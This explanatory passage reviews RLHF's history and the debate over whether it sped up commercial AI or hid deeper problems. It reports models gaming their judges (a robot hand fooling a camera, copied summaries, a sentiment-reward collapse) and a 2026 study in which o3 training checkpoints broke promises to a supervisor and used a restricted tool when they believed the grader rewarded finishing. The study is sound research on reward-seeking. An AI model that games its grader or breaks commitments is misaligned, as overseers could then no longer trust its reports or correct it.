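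Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which he was still revising in November 2026, divides the history into three periods: preferences in reinforcement learning up to 2018, language models from 2019 to 2022, and the years since ChatGPT. Its chapter *A Tiny History of RLHF* deliberately concentrates on the work that led to ChatGPT and refers readers to surveys for the rest. This is a reasonable way to explain a product, but a reader who knows only this history could easily conclude that the idea began at OpenAI and DeepMind.

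Lambert, Gilbert and Zick looked further back because, they argued, RLHF had inherited its mathematics from control theory without anyone checking whether the assumptions still held. In control problems, such as using as little energy as possible, the reward has a clear best value and does not change, whereas human preferences shift over time, and combining those of many people raises the question of whose should count. They also objected that companies let outsiders test their finished chatbots but almost never released the reward models, where the choice of values takes place.

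### Did RLHF speed up commercial AI?

Some people who share Christiano's worries about advanced AI argue that RLHF brought dangerous systems closer by turning language models into profitable products. In 2023, Christiano published a defence of his RLHF work from 2017 to 2020.

He argued that the work was worth doing because more ambitious methods need the same parts. Debate and recursive reward modelling also train a system on expensive human judgements, so someone had to make the simple version work first. A working version would also reveal which of the predicted failures were real. He thought the commercial effect was small, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well and other people would have developed RLHF once it became valuable. He guessed that all his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

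Critics pointed to ChatGPT, which had come out weeks earlier. ChatGPT set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and UBS estimated that it reached 100 million monthly users within two months. One critic estimated that it led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He attributed at least half of that to RLHF, which he saw as the only substantial difference from GPT-3. He also recalled safety researchers assuring him, before ChatGPT, that RLHF would not matter much commercially.

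Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a great deal since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT was free, easy to use and built for conversation. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. The reception of text-davinci-003 gives his argument some support, since that model had also been trained with PPO and came out in the same week as ChatGPT, but attracted nothing like the same attention.

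But this does not show that a chatbot without RLHF would have done as well. Labellers had clearly preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model of the same size. A company may also care more about avoiding terrible answers than about improving the average one. Microsoft's Bing chatbot became notorious for hostile replies in February 2023, and some observers guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Others blamed poor training data, since earlier models without RLHF had not behaved so badly. In his book, Lambert sides with the critics on this point and credits RLHF with enabling ChatGPT's success.

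The disagreement narrowed once the two sides compared numbers. The critic counted $10 billion in extra investment out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion invested in AI, or 2% to 5%, and Christiano accepted that this was plausible. Christiano estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks because he thought the extra money would go disproportionately to the most advanced research. He was more worried that competition between very large companies would make them careless and make regulation harder. All these figures are guesses, and they concern ChatGPT as a whole, so the share due to RLHF is smaller.

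Christiano found a different objection more convincing. He had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results with medium-sized versions of GPT-3, but he underestimated the model size needed by a factor of about a hundred. If the methods RLHF was meant to prepare for could not work until later, safety researchers could have left RLHF to others and spent those years on something else. This objection weakens his case more than the argument about investment does, because it reduces the benefit of working on RLHF early, regardless of how much harm the work did.

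### Did it hide deeper problems?

The other main criticism is that RLHF trains a model to look good to the people judging it. If RLHF removes the visible signs of a problem but not the cause, developers may stop looking for the cause. Early examples were the robot hand in front of the camera and the GPT-2 summaries that labellers liked because they were copied from the source text.

Christiano accepted that some bad behaviour looks fine, but he pointed out that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train them with weak judges and have stronger ones check the results. He thought RLHF made realistic examples of deception easier to produce and study. He expected that without RLHF, developers would cover the same faults with cruder fixes rather than look for deeper solutions.

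*Compendium of problems with RLHF* adds that reinforcement learning makes a language model more goal-directed. It repeats Christiano's story of an OpenAI model that was trained too long on a reward for positive sentiment, settled on wedding parties as the most positive subject, and steered every prompt towards one. An ordinary language model would continue each prompt in whatever direction suited the text. The reference KL penalty limits this kind of collapse, but it does not show what goal a model has learned.

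Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tried to measure exactly that. They call a model *reward-seeking* if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, where a grader is anything that scores its output. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves just like one that cares about their wishes. The researchers therefore had to make the two conflict:

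1. They took two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers.
2. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.
3. Both copies then took the same test. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it could not finish the task without it.

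They used documents because a model that reads about a grader's preferences in its prompt may suspect a test. The models came from different stages of one reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives these rates of broken promises:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
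|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late model's 87% was also close to its rate before it read any of the documents. In 14 coding tests, where the conflict was over harmless matters such as quotation mark style, the later models again tended to side more with the grader, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. To check the method, the researchers applied it to a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat on tests. That version shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

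These results support the critics' worry in one respect. Researchers usually fix a flawed reward by collecting more feedback on the cases where it fails. But a model that correctly predicts the feedback scores well on those cases too, so the added training doesn't correct it and may only teach it more precisely what the grader wants.

However, the o3 run trained the model for ability, without safety training, and the grader in the documents checked answers by program. The run therefore did not test RLHF or show how the finished model would behave after safety training. Developers would probably have used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning even if no one had first trained models on human preferences. The findings are a better argument against relying on human approval as the main safeguard than against having developed RLHF in 2017.
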